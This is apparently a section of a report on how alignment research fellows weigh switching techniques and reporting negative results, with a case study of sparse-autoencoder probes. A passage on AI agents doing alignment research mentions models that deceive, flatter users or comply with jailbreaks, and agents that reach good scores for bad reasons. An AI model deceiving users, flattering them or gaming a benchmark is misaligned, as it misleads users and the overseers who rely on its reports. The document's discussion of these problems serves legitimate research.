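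They matched a public list of retractions to 13,455 papers in their database, then identified 164,988 authors who had cited one of these papers before its retraction. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in these authors' work after the retraction with the change among similar researchers who had not cited the paper. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the extra change in the first group is the effect of the retraction.

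Relative to the comparison group, the exposed authors' pivot size rose by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both effects were larger for authors who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly, as one would expect if the retraction was the cause. Authors who cite a paper in all their work may have to rethink a whole line of research when it is retracted, whereas losing a single citation in an introduction changes almost nothing.

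These numbers are small, though 0.4 points is about 8% of an average hit rate of 5%. The exposed authors' loss is oddly large for how little they moved. Across all papers, the hit rate is 5.2 points lower for the largest pivots than for the smallest. If the smallest are near 0 and the largest near 1, a rise of 0.025 should lower the hit rate by only about 0.13 points, which is about a third of what the exposed authors lost.

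Several things could explain the gap. A forced move may go worse than a chosen one. The authors may also have had half-finished papers that relied on the retracted work, or readers may have trusted and cited the whole area less. The last two would hurt an author who didn't move at all, and in the model they amount to a fall in p. If they account for most of the gap, then most of the loss came from the failure and relatively little from changing direction. That would be a reason for a fellow to move, because staying wouldn't avoid most of the loss. The data aren't enough to tell how much of the loss came from moving, since an average of 0.025 could come from many people barely moving and a few moving a long way.

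A retraction is also more abrupt than the decline of a technique. It happens on a specific date, and it often means that someone made a serious mistake or committed fraud. When a technique loses to a baseline, its users can argue for years about whether anyone tested it properly, and the earlier papers remain valid descriptions of what their authors did.

A failed replication is closer to this. Hill and colleagues also based a test on a well-known 2015 project in which psychologists repeated 100 studies from three journals and failed to replicate 64 of the results. They treat it as a much smaller case study, and 64 papers from one year of one discipline are weak evidence compared with the retractions.

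According to *Self-correction in science*, a retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half in the following years, while a failed replication appears to have a much weaker effect, if any. So p may fall slowly after a first negative result about a technique. This gives a fellow time to change techniques, but also time to write a second paper with one that is falling out of use.

It also matters whose mistake it was. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied researchers whose papers were retracted, rather than the people who cited those papers. Each of these researchers' earlier papers, including some published up to a decade before, lost an average of 6.9% of its citations a year compared with closely matched papers. In effect, readers lowered their estimates of G as well as S. But the loss disappeared when the researchers had reported the error themselves. This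 is relevant to whether a fellow should report a negative result, although researchers who report their own errors may also have made more innocent mistakes. A fellow whose technique works less well than hoped hasn't made an error, and has no obvious reason to expect their other papers to lose citations.

### Switching topics over a career

Studies of whole careers have more mixed results. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019), Zeng, Shen and colleagues examined 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They built a network of each physicist's papers, linking two papers if they shared a reference, and treated clusters in the network as topics. They counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers by a physicist were in different clusters. Most physicists had only three or four sizeable clusters.

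The most productive tenth of these physicists switched less than average for about the first twelve years of their careers, and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Zeng and colleagues found much the same among computer scientists, whose field is closer to alignment.

Even so, switching early can still be reasonable. Zeng and colleagues note that a scientist may switch often because the topic is too hard to get results in. In that case, the lack of results causes the switching, and a fellow stuck with a failing technique would gain nothing by imitating the people who stayed, most of whom presumably had something that worked. The sample also includes only people who went on to write 50 papers, so it leaves out anyone whose first topic ended their career.

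Switching looks good if the measure is how disruptive a researcher's papers are. Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, covered 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers and found that more switching went with more disruptive papers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose inventory of 105 studies in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* includes Yang's, describe disruptive work as breaking with the past and making earlier approaches obsolete, rather than extending them. They mention a decline in topic switching as one possible reason why papers have become less disruptive, but Zeng and colleagues found that switching has become more common. The two studies define topics differently and cover different fields, so both may be right.

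Hill and Yang can both be right, because a paper may break with earlier work without being one of the most cited in its field, and many heavily cited papers just extend a popular method. But a fellow looking for a job in the next six months probably gets more from a heavily cited paper that extends a popular method.

There is also some evidence that the loss is temporary. *The impact of switching research fields*, in Physics Today, describes a study in which Jia and colleagues compared an earlier and a later set of papers by the same scientist. Among scientists who changed topic, those who had moved further tended to have a greater impact with their later papers. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, because a researcher's work can have less impact just after a move and do well later. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the researcher's previous three years of work, while Jia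 and colleagues compared whole sets of papers, and so studied people who kept publishing after the move. Jia's comparison doesn't show that the move caused the improvement, and people whose moves went badly may have stopped publishing.

Trying several topics early may even build transferable skills. Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about how they had divided their time between topics as doctoral students and postdocs, then tracked their output for 15 years after the doctorate. Output was highest among those who had spent a moderate share of their time on their first topic, and lower among those who had spent very little or nearly all of their time on it. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, where Shibayama works, says that exploring a topic by trial and error builds creative skills that carry over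 to other topics, and that the benefit lasts more than ten years after a switch.

Of these studies, this survey comes closest to addressing the split between G and S, and it suggests that the split isn't fixed when someone chooses a project. If two fellows each spend twelve weeks on SAEs, one might follow the mentor's method and get a clean result, while the other tries several versions, works out why they fail, and ends up with a messier paper and a larger G. But the survey relies on scientists' memories of how they spent their time years earlier, and a doctorate plus a postdoc gives far more room for trial and error than a fellowship.

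### Leaving the mentor's topics

For a fellow, changing technique often means moving away from the mentor's work. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) studied this using records of 37,157 mentors and protégés who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

They mainly wanted to know whether good mentors make good scientists, which is hard to tell because good mentors also attract good students. So they matched mentors whose careers were similar up to a certain year on eleven measures, including citations and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The future prizewinners' students got first jobs at universities of about the same rank as the other students did, which suggests that employers saw them as equally promising. Yet, with other factors held fixed, the prizewinners'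 students were about twice as likely to win prizes themselves.

The same regressions, on 18,265 observations, include how much a protégé's topics differed from the mentor's. Protégés whose topics differed more were more likely to win a prize, to enter the US National Academy of Sciences and to become what Ma and colleagues call superstars, meaning those who did both and were among the most cited quarter of their field. Protégés who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to achieve any of the three. The size of this second effect is unclear because the paper gives two different figures for prizes. In the text, going from none to all of one's papers with the mentor lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which would divide the odds by about 4.5. In the regression table, the drop is around 3, which would divide them by about 20.

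Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors pass on mostly tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem or frame a question, and that students can apply it to new topics. If so, the most valuable thing a fellow gets from a mentor is part of G.

Other explanations are less flattering. The most able students may be the most likely to have their own ideas, and would have done well on any topic. Someone who stops publishing soon after the doctorate will have written most of their few papers with their mentor, and won't win a prize. Prizes are also a poor measure of success for a fellow who needs a job. Students of future prizewinners had fewer citations than other students, 28 a year against 37, for about ten years after graduating before they overtook them, and many people in alignment doubt that they have that long.

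Staying close to a mentor's work seems to help trainees stay in research at all. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) examined which trainees in the life sciences went on to train at least one graduate student or postdoc of their own. Trainees were more likely to do so if their publications resembled their mentors', but less likely if their mentors' publications resembled one another.

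The two findings are compatible if similarity helps people get their first secure position and independence helps them do outstanding work once they have it. This is speculative, because neither study follows people through both stages with the same measures. If it is right, a fellow might do well to change technique while keeping ties to the mentor, and to find a second mentor who works on something else. This is easier in the shared streams described earlier than in a stream with one mentor.

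### What would count as a pivot in alignment

Someone who moves from SAEs to probes would hardly register as a pivot in Hill and colleagues' data. Suppose that 60% of the references in a fellow's SAE papers go to a preprint server, 25% to one large machine learning conference and 15% to another. In the new paper on probes, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The cosine similarity is

0.40 / (0.667 × 0.612) ≈ 0.98,

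so the pivot size is about 0.02. The measure treats a preprint series as a single venue, whatever the subject of the preprints. A fellow could replace every reference on SAEs with one on probes and have a pivot size of exactly 0, as long as the papers came from the same places in the same proportions.

Hill and colleagues included only researchers with at least five works, which would exclude most fellows. The slightly milder penalty they found early in a career may therefore not extend to someone with a single paper.

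Many fellows already made their large pivot when they moved into alignment from another field. A physicist who joins an interpretability stream stops citing physics journals and starts citing machine learning conferences, which could easily give a pivot size near 1. Switching to probes a year later is a much smaller pivot, so if the penalty applies to them at all, it applies to their first alignment paper, whichever technique they use.

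So the fall from 7.4% to 2.2% is not a forecast for people who leave SAEs. They probably will lose less if they make a shorter move, though, because the reasons for that pattern are general. A researcher who stays in interpretability keeps the code for extracting activations, the datasets and the habit of checking results on several models. They lose their feel for training SAEs and their standing among people who care about SAEs.

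The split between G and S therefore depends on where the researcher goes next. In the first record above, with G = 60 and S = 40, perhaps 25 of the 40 specific points would help with any method that works on activations. Those 25 points count in full to an employer who wants someone to train probes, so at p = 0.3 the record is worth 60 + 25 + 0.3 × 15 = 89.5, the same as the second record. To an employer who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, it may still be worth 72. A researcher usually loses least by moving to the nearest useful technique.

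In the retraction study, an average pivot of only 0.025 was accompanied by a measurable loss. This gives researchers who have lost a result their work relied on some reason for caution, even if their pivot is small.

### When AI agents can do the implementation

In all of these studies, learning a technique took a person weeks or months. A study published in August by Anthropic (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this will remain true. Its researchers asked AI agents to do one kind of alignment research task, further training a language model to stop it from misbehaving in a specific way. The study covered ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

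Anthropic had its model Claude run the training autonomously and measured the results on public benchmarks. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the starting model and perfect performance it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% on a deception test would close half the gap. Claude's methods improved safety scores while keeping the models' other abilities intact. On deception, Anthropic's first example, the best method also held up in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger. It outperformed methods based on experienced researchers' ideas.

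In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an Anthropic study from April, Claude had already worked on a different problem, which was how weak models can supervise the training of stronger ones. So the agents weren't tied to one type of experiment.

Neither study looked at anyone's career, so what follows is inference. If an agent can write the training code for a probe, run it and fix the obvious bugs, a fellow in a ten-week program may need one week instead of four to start getting results with the probe. The time saved would raise the chance of finishing a second paper, which determined whether switching was worth it in the earlier example.

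Everyone else can use the same agents, which should make skill with any one technique worth less. If the agents halve S in the first record, from 40 to 20, the record is worth 60 + 18 = 78 instead of 96 while the technique is still in favour. If p then falls to 0.3, it is worth 66. The researcher now loses 12 points from the failure instead of 24, but only because they had already lost 18 when the agents reduced the value of the skill. People whose technique never fails would lose those 18 points too.

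G wouldn't be safe either, since it includes coding. Experimental judgment may keep its value for longer, especially the ability to notice when an agent has produced a good score for a bad reason. But on deception, the agents came up with better ideas than experienced people did and also carried them out, so judgment may not be out of reach. It helped that each task came with a benchmark. There is no such score for whether an SAE feature is named correctly or a question is worth asking, and a newcomer might do better to practise on such problems.

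Comparisons between SAEs and a baseline can be scored, so an agent could train both on dozens of labelled datasets in the first few days of a fellowship while the fellow checks that neither method has an unfair advantage. At present, fellows might not find out until week eight that the technique does worse than the baseline. If they found out in week two, they would still have most of the program left to try something else.

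## Why a dependent researcher might hold back a negative result

A fellow who learns in week two that a technique performs worse than its baseline has time to try something else, but must also decide what to do with the result. Negative results more often go unreported because of earlier choices that seemed reasonable at the time than because someone hid a finished paper.

### Where negative results disappear

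Some negative results never appear because the researcher chose a weak baseline. Suppose a fellow spends eight weeks on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifier and one afternoon on a probe to compare it with. The SAE classifier scores 89% and the probe, on default settings, scores 86%, but a few days of tuning would have raised the probe to 91%. The fellow hasn't hidden a negative result, because the comparison never produced one. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examines 76 articles that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow and similar problems, a field with an unusually high share of positive results. Weak baselines make results in that field look too good, and selective reporting then removes many of the remaining negative results.

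Dependence on a technique probably does the most harm when the researcher compares it with a baseline. They train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with their mentor's code and advice and weeks of practice, but build the baseline from whatever they remember from a course. This can favor SAEs even if the researcher doesn't want them to win, because someone who has only ever trained SAEs will train them better than anything else.

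If the SAE still loses, the fellow can try a larger dictionary, another layer or a different penalty. Often they should, but stopping at the first success is risky. If SAEs have no real advantage, and each version has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck, then there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of ten independent versions will appear to succeed. Versions tested on the same data aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. A fellow who depends on SAEs knows more versions to try and has more reason to hope that the next one will work.

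Many researchers who get a null result (no clear effect) drop the project. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 survey experiments that an American program had approved after peer review. The full list was available, so the unpublished studies could be counted too. Only 20% of the studies with null results appeared in print, against about 60% of those with strong results, according to EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a digest for science editors. The gap was even wider at the writing stage, where null results were 60 percentage points less likely to become a manuscript. Most of the missing null results were therefore never submitted to a journal, though many researchers may not have written them up because they expected a rejection.

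Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why No News Is Still Important News in Research* reports that nine of these authors said they had moved to other experiments, and two eventually published papers that supported their original hypothesis with different evidence. The later evidence may have been better, but a reader who never saw the null result can't judge whether it was.

Depending on one technique could make a fellow either more or less likely to publish a negative result. A fellow who knows only sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may give up less by writing up a failure than one who can also train probes, because the first fellow's alternative is another SAE project, which that fellow now has reason to doubt.

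The write-up can also soften a negative result. "SAEs do worse than a simple probe" becomes "SAEs are competitive with probes and offer readable features", and the scores go in an appendix. Both sentences may be true. The mentor is often a co-author with a say over the abstract, so a fellow who needs the mentor's reference is in a weak position to object. Journals sometimes want the same change. In *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, part of a report by the publisher Springer Nature, a medical researcher in Denmark describes a rejection after six months of extra work, followed by two years of submissions to 11 more journals. A journal accepted the paper only after its angle had become "slightly less negative".

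Of the reasons to hold back a negative result, fear of rejection depends least on the fellow's own situation, because reviewers don't know how many other techniques the author can use. But the obvious reviewers for a paper on sparse autoencoders are people who work on them, and they may depend on the technique themselves. Rejection is also less final in alignment than in medicine, because a fellow can post the paper on a preprint server or a forum, where colleagues will find it, though it may then count for less on a resume.

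### A rule for deciding whether to report

Once a fellow has a solid negative result, they have to decide whether to spend several weeks writing it up. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, since nobody has estimated these quantities. A researcher who thinks only of their own career should report if

qc + r > dL + m + a,

where

- q is the chance of publication, here 0.4
- c is the credit that a publication brings, here 10
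- r is the gain in reputation for honesty, here 1
- d is how much the report lowers the technique's chance of survival, here 0.05
- L is what the researcher loses if the technique dies, here 20
- m is the cost to the relationship with the mentor
- a is the value of spending the time on something else, here 3.

L corresponds to pS in the previous section, the part of a researcher's record that would lose its value if employers stopped valuing the technique. A researcher with S = 40 and p = 0.5 has 20 points at stake.

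The left side is 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5. On the right, dL is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the total depends on the mentor.

| Mentor | m | dL + m + a | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | −1 | 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 | Yes |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | Yes |
| Displeased | 3 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | No |

One junior paper rarely discredits a technique, so the fellow's stake in SAEs adds only one point against reporting. A displeased mentor adds three, and so does the other work the fellow could be doing. The stake still matters when the decision is close. If L doubles to 40 and the mentor is neutral, the right side rises to 5, which equals the left.

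The mentor may be displeased because they also depend on the technique. A mentor who has built a career on SAEs might have an L of 100, and would then lose 5 points from the same paper. A fellow can therefore face strong pressure from the mentor to protect a technique even if they have little invested in it. If the mentor has already moved on, even a fellow with a lot invested may face none.

L and d also change as the technique ages. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, L falls to 12, so the fellow has less to protect. If three other groups are running the same comparison, one of them will probably publish soon, so by staying silent the fellow does almost nothing for the technique and loses the credit for being early.

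The rule leaves out both the wish to be honest for its own sake and the interests of people who would otherwise waste months repeating the experiment. Many people enter alignment because they are worried about AI, and they may care a good deal about both. The rule also treats reporting as a single conscious choice, so it is a poor guide to weak baselines, which a researcher may use without consciously choosing to.

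### What researchers say about null results

For its report *The state of null results*, Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers from all disciplines in late 2024 and early 2025. The survey gives rough evidence on several of these quantities. It defined a null result as one that doesn't confirm the desired hypothesis, such as finding that a new method brings no significant improvement. The definition also covers experiments too weak to settle anything, so the survey mixes negative results with inconclusive ones.

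According to *Current practices in sharing null results*, another part of the report, 53% of all respondents had worked on a project with mostly or only null results. Among people with such results, 68% had shared them or tried to, and 30% had submitted a paper on them to a journal. The last two percentages are based on 7,057 people, which is oddly large because it is 64% of the sample, not 53%.

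Of the early-career researchers with null results, 59% had shared some or tried to, against 69% in mid-career and 75% of seniors. Springer Nature points out that seniors have probably had more null results and so more chances to share one. This could easily explain the gap, even if juniors are no more likely to hold back any given result. If each null result had a 59% chance of being shared, independently of the others, a senior with two would have shared at least one 83% of the time.

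The survey's clearest answers about obstacles come from 1,489 people who had null results, thought it important to share them, and hadn't tried. They could choose several concerns: 69% thought journals were unlikely to accept null results, 25% said their co-authors or research group wouldn't want to share them, 20% found sharing too time-consuming, and 13% feared harm to their careers. In the rule's terms, most worried about q, and nearly twice as many mentioned colleagues as career damage. This fits the idea that m matters, though the figures show how many people had each concern, not how much it influenced them.

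They may be too pessimistic about q. Of 11,069 respondents, 82% agreed that journals are less likely to accept null results. Yet of the 2,119 who had submitted a paper consisting mostly or only of null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their latest one, 37% reported a rejection, and the rest couldn't remember. Authors presumably submit their better null results, and some of the 58% will have tried several journals. With q = 0.58, the left side of the rule rises to 6.8, still just short of the 7 needed when the mentor is displeased.

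Among the 1,228 people whose latest null paper had been accepted, 20% reported a benefit to their career and 6% reported harm. For reputation, 20% reported a gain and 3% a loss. These numbers are encouraging for r, but the survey included only people who expected to publish again, so it probably missed anyone whose negative result had ended their research career.

Two individual accounts come closer to the situation of someone who tests a popular technique. An American physics professor showed that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, and lost a grant. Other researchers now cite the paper often, but the professor calls the effect on their career "entirely negative". An American materials scientist showed that false positives were sustaining a line of research on removing sulfur from coal. That research nearly stopped, so hardly anyone was left to cite the paper, but the scientist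 gained a reputation as "a careful, trustworthy researcher". A successful refutation can bring few citations but a strong reputation, which helps a fellow only if employers hear about it.

### The same study with a different result

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) gave economists descriptions of the same studies with different results, to test whether readers mark down null results. Surveys can't separate this from the possibility that studies with null results are simply worse. Of the 14,087 economists invited from leading institutions, 480 took part. Each read four descriptions, such as one of a trial that gave students from low-income families $8,000 in aid. Some read that the aid had raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and others that it had raised it by 1.1. Both estimates had a standard error of 2.9, so they were equally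 precise.

The economists judged the null versions 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a drop of about a quarter. They also rated these versions lower in quality and importance. PhD students and journal editors among the respondents applied much the same penalty, and it hardly changed when the study was by PhD students instead of professors.

Null results lost a further 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.4) when experts had forecast a large effect. A fellow who reports that a fashionable technique doesn't help is in a similar position. In a second experiment, with 95 PhD students and early-career researchers, the overall penalty was 19.8 points. Participants also judged the null results to be much less precise, even though the standard errors were identical. Chopra and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that mistakes in statistical reasoning cause some of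 the penalty.

Some of it may be sensible, though. An estimate of 1.1 with a standard error of 2.9 has a 95% interval from about −4.6 to 6.8, so it can't rule out the 6.6-point effect in the other version. In this report's terms, the result is inconclusive. A fellow who compares two classifiers on many thousands of test cases can rule out any useful advantage, and readers may judge that finding more favorably. The experiment also measured what a small, self-selected group of economists believed about publication, not what journals did.

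Machine learning has few statistics of this kind, but Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, make an important distinction for fellows between findings that a new method fails to beat existing ones and findings that an established method works less well than people thought. They think the second kind is better regarded and published more often, though they give no counts and admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results. They do give good examples, such as a 1994 paper on why recurrent networks were hard to train, which led to the long short-term memory network, a new design that dealt with the problem.

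Showing that ordinary SAEs lose to probes gives a fellow a result about an established method. But if a mentor asks for a better way to train SAEs and the fellow's version turns out no better than the old one, the result is about a failed new method. If q is only 0.1 for such a paper, the left side of the rule is 2, and the paper isn't worth writing even with a supportive mentor. Streams built around improving one technique will tend to produce failed new methods, so outsiders may hear little about how many improvements didn't work.

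Karl and colleagues also address the complaint that a negative result may just reflect bad tuning or a bug. They reply that a positive result may reflect lucky tuning or favorable datasets, so reviewers should check both equally. They are right, but a reader who trusts the technique more than they trust an unknown author will still suspect the author made a mistake.

### Following the consensus

Economists have studied this sort of suspicion in work on herding. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who care about their reputation in the labor market, and who may therefore copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Employers in the model can't see ability directly, but able managers tend to receive the same information, while less able ones receive noise. A manager who goes against a colleague therefore looks less able, while one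 who makes the same mistake as everyone else can blame bad luck. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, later showed that managers in this model will herd even when able managers' information isn't correlated, except in degenerate cases.

In early 2024, when many groups were reporting progress with SAEs, a fellow whose SAE lost to a probe had a reason to hold the result back. An employer could conclude that SAEs were overrated or that the fellow couldn't train one, and the second explanation would have come to mind more easily. But herding discourages any result that goes against the consensus, whether positive or negative. Once doubts about SAEs had spread in 2025, it became safer to report a failure, and a fellow with a good SAE result had more reason to hesitate. A run of negative papers after a technique falls from favour therefore doesn't prove that people had been withholding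 negative results.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the young. In their model, managers want to look like fast learners. Early on, they exaggerate their own information and change course too sharply. Later they become too conservative, because a big change would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. Applied to alignment, the worry would be that fellows overstate negative results. A fellow would dismiss SAEs after one bad result on one dataset, while the mentor would give up on them too slowly.

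Evidence from finance mostly favours herding. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied analysts who forecast company profits. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, over bold ones. They also stayed closer to the consensus and revised their forecasts more often. The frequent revisions might fit Prendergast and Stole's picture, or the analysts might just have been catching up with everyone else.

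Companies publish their profits, so an analyst's employer soon learns whether a forecast was right. No similar announcement settles claims about SAEs, and researchers can disagree about them for years. That could strengthen herding, since employers have less evidence to judge a researcher by besides other researchers' opinions. It could also weaken the penalty for being wrong, which would leave young researchers freer to exaggerate.

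### Why newcomers might report more freely

There is a good case that fellows are the people most likely to publish a negative result. Everyone who uses a popular technique has a reason to read evidence that it doesn't work, and later papers have to address that evidence. A successful refutation might bring a credit of 30 instead of 10, which would make the left side of the rule 0.4 × 30 + 1 = 13. The mentor's displeasure would then have to subtract more than 9 points before silence became the better choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison with this kind of negative result, and Nanda, who had taught SAEs to newcomers, was a co-author.

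Fellows also have less invested. A mentor may have fifteen papers on SAEs, a team that trains them and years of public statements about their promise, while the fellow has one twelve-week project. The fellow has no predictions to take back and can learn a new technique without disrupting a team.

A fellow has less reputation to lose than a mentor, but can lose a larger share of it. If reputation were measured in points, a mentor who lost 100 out of 500 would still have a job, while a fellow who lost 20 out of 60 might not get one. This is a real worry, but the damage comes more from the technique's failure than from reporting it. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are going to lose their standing, the fellow loses those 20 points whether or not they report the result, and a respected negative paper may be the quickest way to earn them back.

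Not every fellow has that opportunity. The first convincing refutation brings much more credit than the sixth, but it requires many datasets and a well-tuned baseline, which are hard to manage in twelve weeks. It also helps to have a well-known co-author who can assure readers that the SAEs were properly trained. A supportive mentor therefore raises q and c as well as lowering m. A fellow with broad evidence against a popular technique and a mentor who wants to know the answer has every reason to publish. The incentive to stay quiet is strongest for a fellow with a modest failure of a little-known variant and a mentor who believes in it, and such failures are probably much more common than broad refutations.

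### How to measure it

No study has measured how often alignment fellows hold back negative results, or whether dependence on a technique makes them more likely to. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs failed to help on a downstream task, but that may be because few people had run the comparison.

A proper study would start, as Franco and colleagues did, with a full list of projects made before anyone knew the results. At MATS, the fellows' midway research plan could also name the main comparison, the baseline and the score that would count as failure. Two years later, researchers from outside the program would use each fellow's logs and final talk to classify the result. They would then check whether a paper, preprint or post reported it, and whether the abstract gave the same impression as the data.

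The study would also record how much of each fellow's past work used the technique and whether their mentor had developed it. Dependent fellows may publish more or less than others whatever they find, so the study should compare the gap between the rates at which each group reports positive and negative results. Suppose dependent fellows reported 90% of their positive results and 40% of their negative ones, while other fellows reported 80% and 60%. The gaps would be 50 and 20 percentage points, so dependence would be associated with a gap 30 points wider.

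The study would need about 97 negative results in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between reporting rates of 60% and 40%. If a third of projects end negatively, that means about 580 projects, or nearly five cohorts the size of MATS's in summer 2026. Comparing the gaps would take more projects. Several programs could pool their data. Luck in how fellows are matched to streams would also help, because the study could compare fellows who applied to the same streams but ended up in different ones.

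Even this would miss negative results hidden by weak baselines, since those projects would appear on the list as successes. To find these results, someone with no stake in the technique would have to rerun a random sample of the positive comparisons with a properly tuned baseline.

A smaller experiment could borrow Chopra and colleagues' method. Alignment employers would read a summary of a fellow's paper and say whether they would interview the author. The summaries would be identical except for whether the SAE beats the probe or loses to it. The experiment could be done in a few weeks and would give a first estimate of c and r, though employers may judge negative results more kindly in a survey than when hiring.

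## A negative result from inside a stream: testing sparse autoencoders as probes

The negative paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues grew out of a two-week project with an encouraging result. Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both of MIT, did the project for the research sprint in Neel Nanda's MATS stream. Nanda proposed it, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind helped supervise. The pair trained probes on an SAE's features instead of on raw activations. Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training sizes, the SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time. This rose to 35% with fewer than 34 training examples, and the probes did better still when many of the training labels were wrong. In their first post, Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

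By February 2025 they had tested 113 datasets and reached the opposite conclusion. They left the first post online and withdrew its main claim in a note at the top.

### Why SAE probes might have won

An activation vector in Gemma-2-9B, the open Google model they used, has about 3,500 entries, so an ordinary probe has about 3,500 weights. With 20 labelled requests, many different settings of those weights will separate harmful from harmless perfectly. Most of them depend on accidents of the sample, such as the harmful requests being slightly longer. If an SAE has a feature for requests about weapons, a probe limited to a few such features can pick up fewer of these accidents. Wrong labels should also do less damage, because a probe using a handful of meaningful features can't easily fit labels flipped at random. Kantamneni and Engels hoped for a similar advantage when one class was rare,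 or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

But an SAE loses some information, so the researchers expected SAE probes to do slightly worse when data were plentiful, clean and balanced. They wanted to know whether a small set of meaningful features could make up for that loss when the data were poor.

### Comparing two toolkits

Each of the 113 datasets asks a yes-or-no question about a text. Some are fairly easy, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, Kantamneni and colleagues took the activation vector at layer 20 for the last token (a word or fragment of a word). They then ran it through the SAE and computed, for each feature i,

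dᵢ = |average strength on "yes" texts − average strength on "no" texts|.

They kept the k features with the largest dᵢ and trained logistic regression on those alone, with k = 16 for a probe that people can easily read and k = 128 for a more accurate one. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped to build, so it would be hard to blame the result on the two fellows training SAEs badly.

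The baselines used the raw activations. Besides logistic regression, Kantamneni and colleagues tried logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation vector, a nearest-neighbor method that copies the labels of similar training texts, a combination of many small decision trees, and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each method.

To avoid counting lucky wins, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The practitioner tries every available method, picks the one with the highest AUC on a separate validation set, and uses it on the test set. The researchers ran this procedure once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added, then compared the test AUCs to measure how much adding the SAE probes helped.

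Adding an SAE probe to the methods being compared can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The SAE probe is chosen for its higher validation score, and the test score falls from 0.90 to 0.88. Adding several SAE probes creates more chances for this mistake, so the procedure puts them at a slight disadvantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. But SAE probes also did worse on average when the researchers compared the best one directly with the best baseline.

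| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly lower average score; chosen on 14 of 113 datasets |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
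| Shifted test data | Language, names or style, on eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

The toolkit procedure selected SAE probes fairly often in the difficult conditions, on up to 40 datasets, but the average score didn't improve. Repeating every condition except the shifted data on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the same overall result.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) now think the early success of SAE probes with wrong labels was probably chance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that the probes were beating the baseline on some very noisy datasets, but when they chose between the two by validation score, they couldn't reliably pick the better one.

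The shifted data show one way an SAE probe can fail. The task in one dataset is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test texts, its AUC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, because the feature doesn't activate on the French phrase at all. Google trained these SAEs mostly on English text, so this failure might be fixable.

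### Three win rates from one test

Up to this point, every probe used only the last token, although the relevant words may come much earlier in a text. In 2024 Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that pool features over the whole text by taking each feature's highest strength at any token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of 60 of their datasets. SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets with pooling, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token.

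A fellow in week nine of a program could have stopped there and written a positive paper, accurately reporting that pooling makes SAE probes win about nine times as often and that they are now the best choice on one dataset in five. But the SAE probe was using the whole text while the baseline was still using one token, so much of the gain might have come from the extra tokens rather than from the SAEs.

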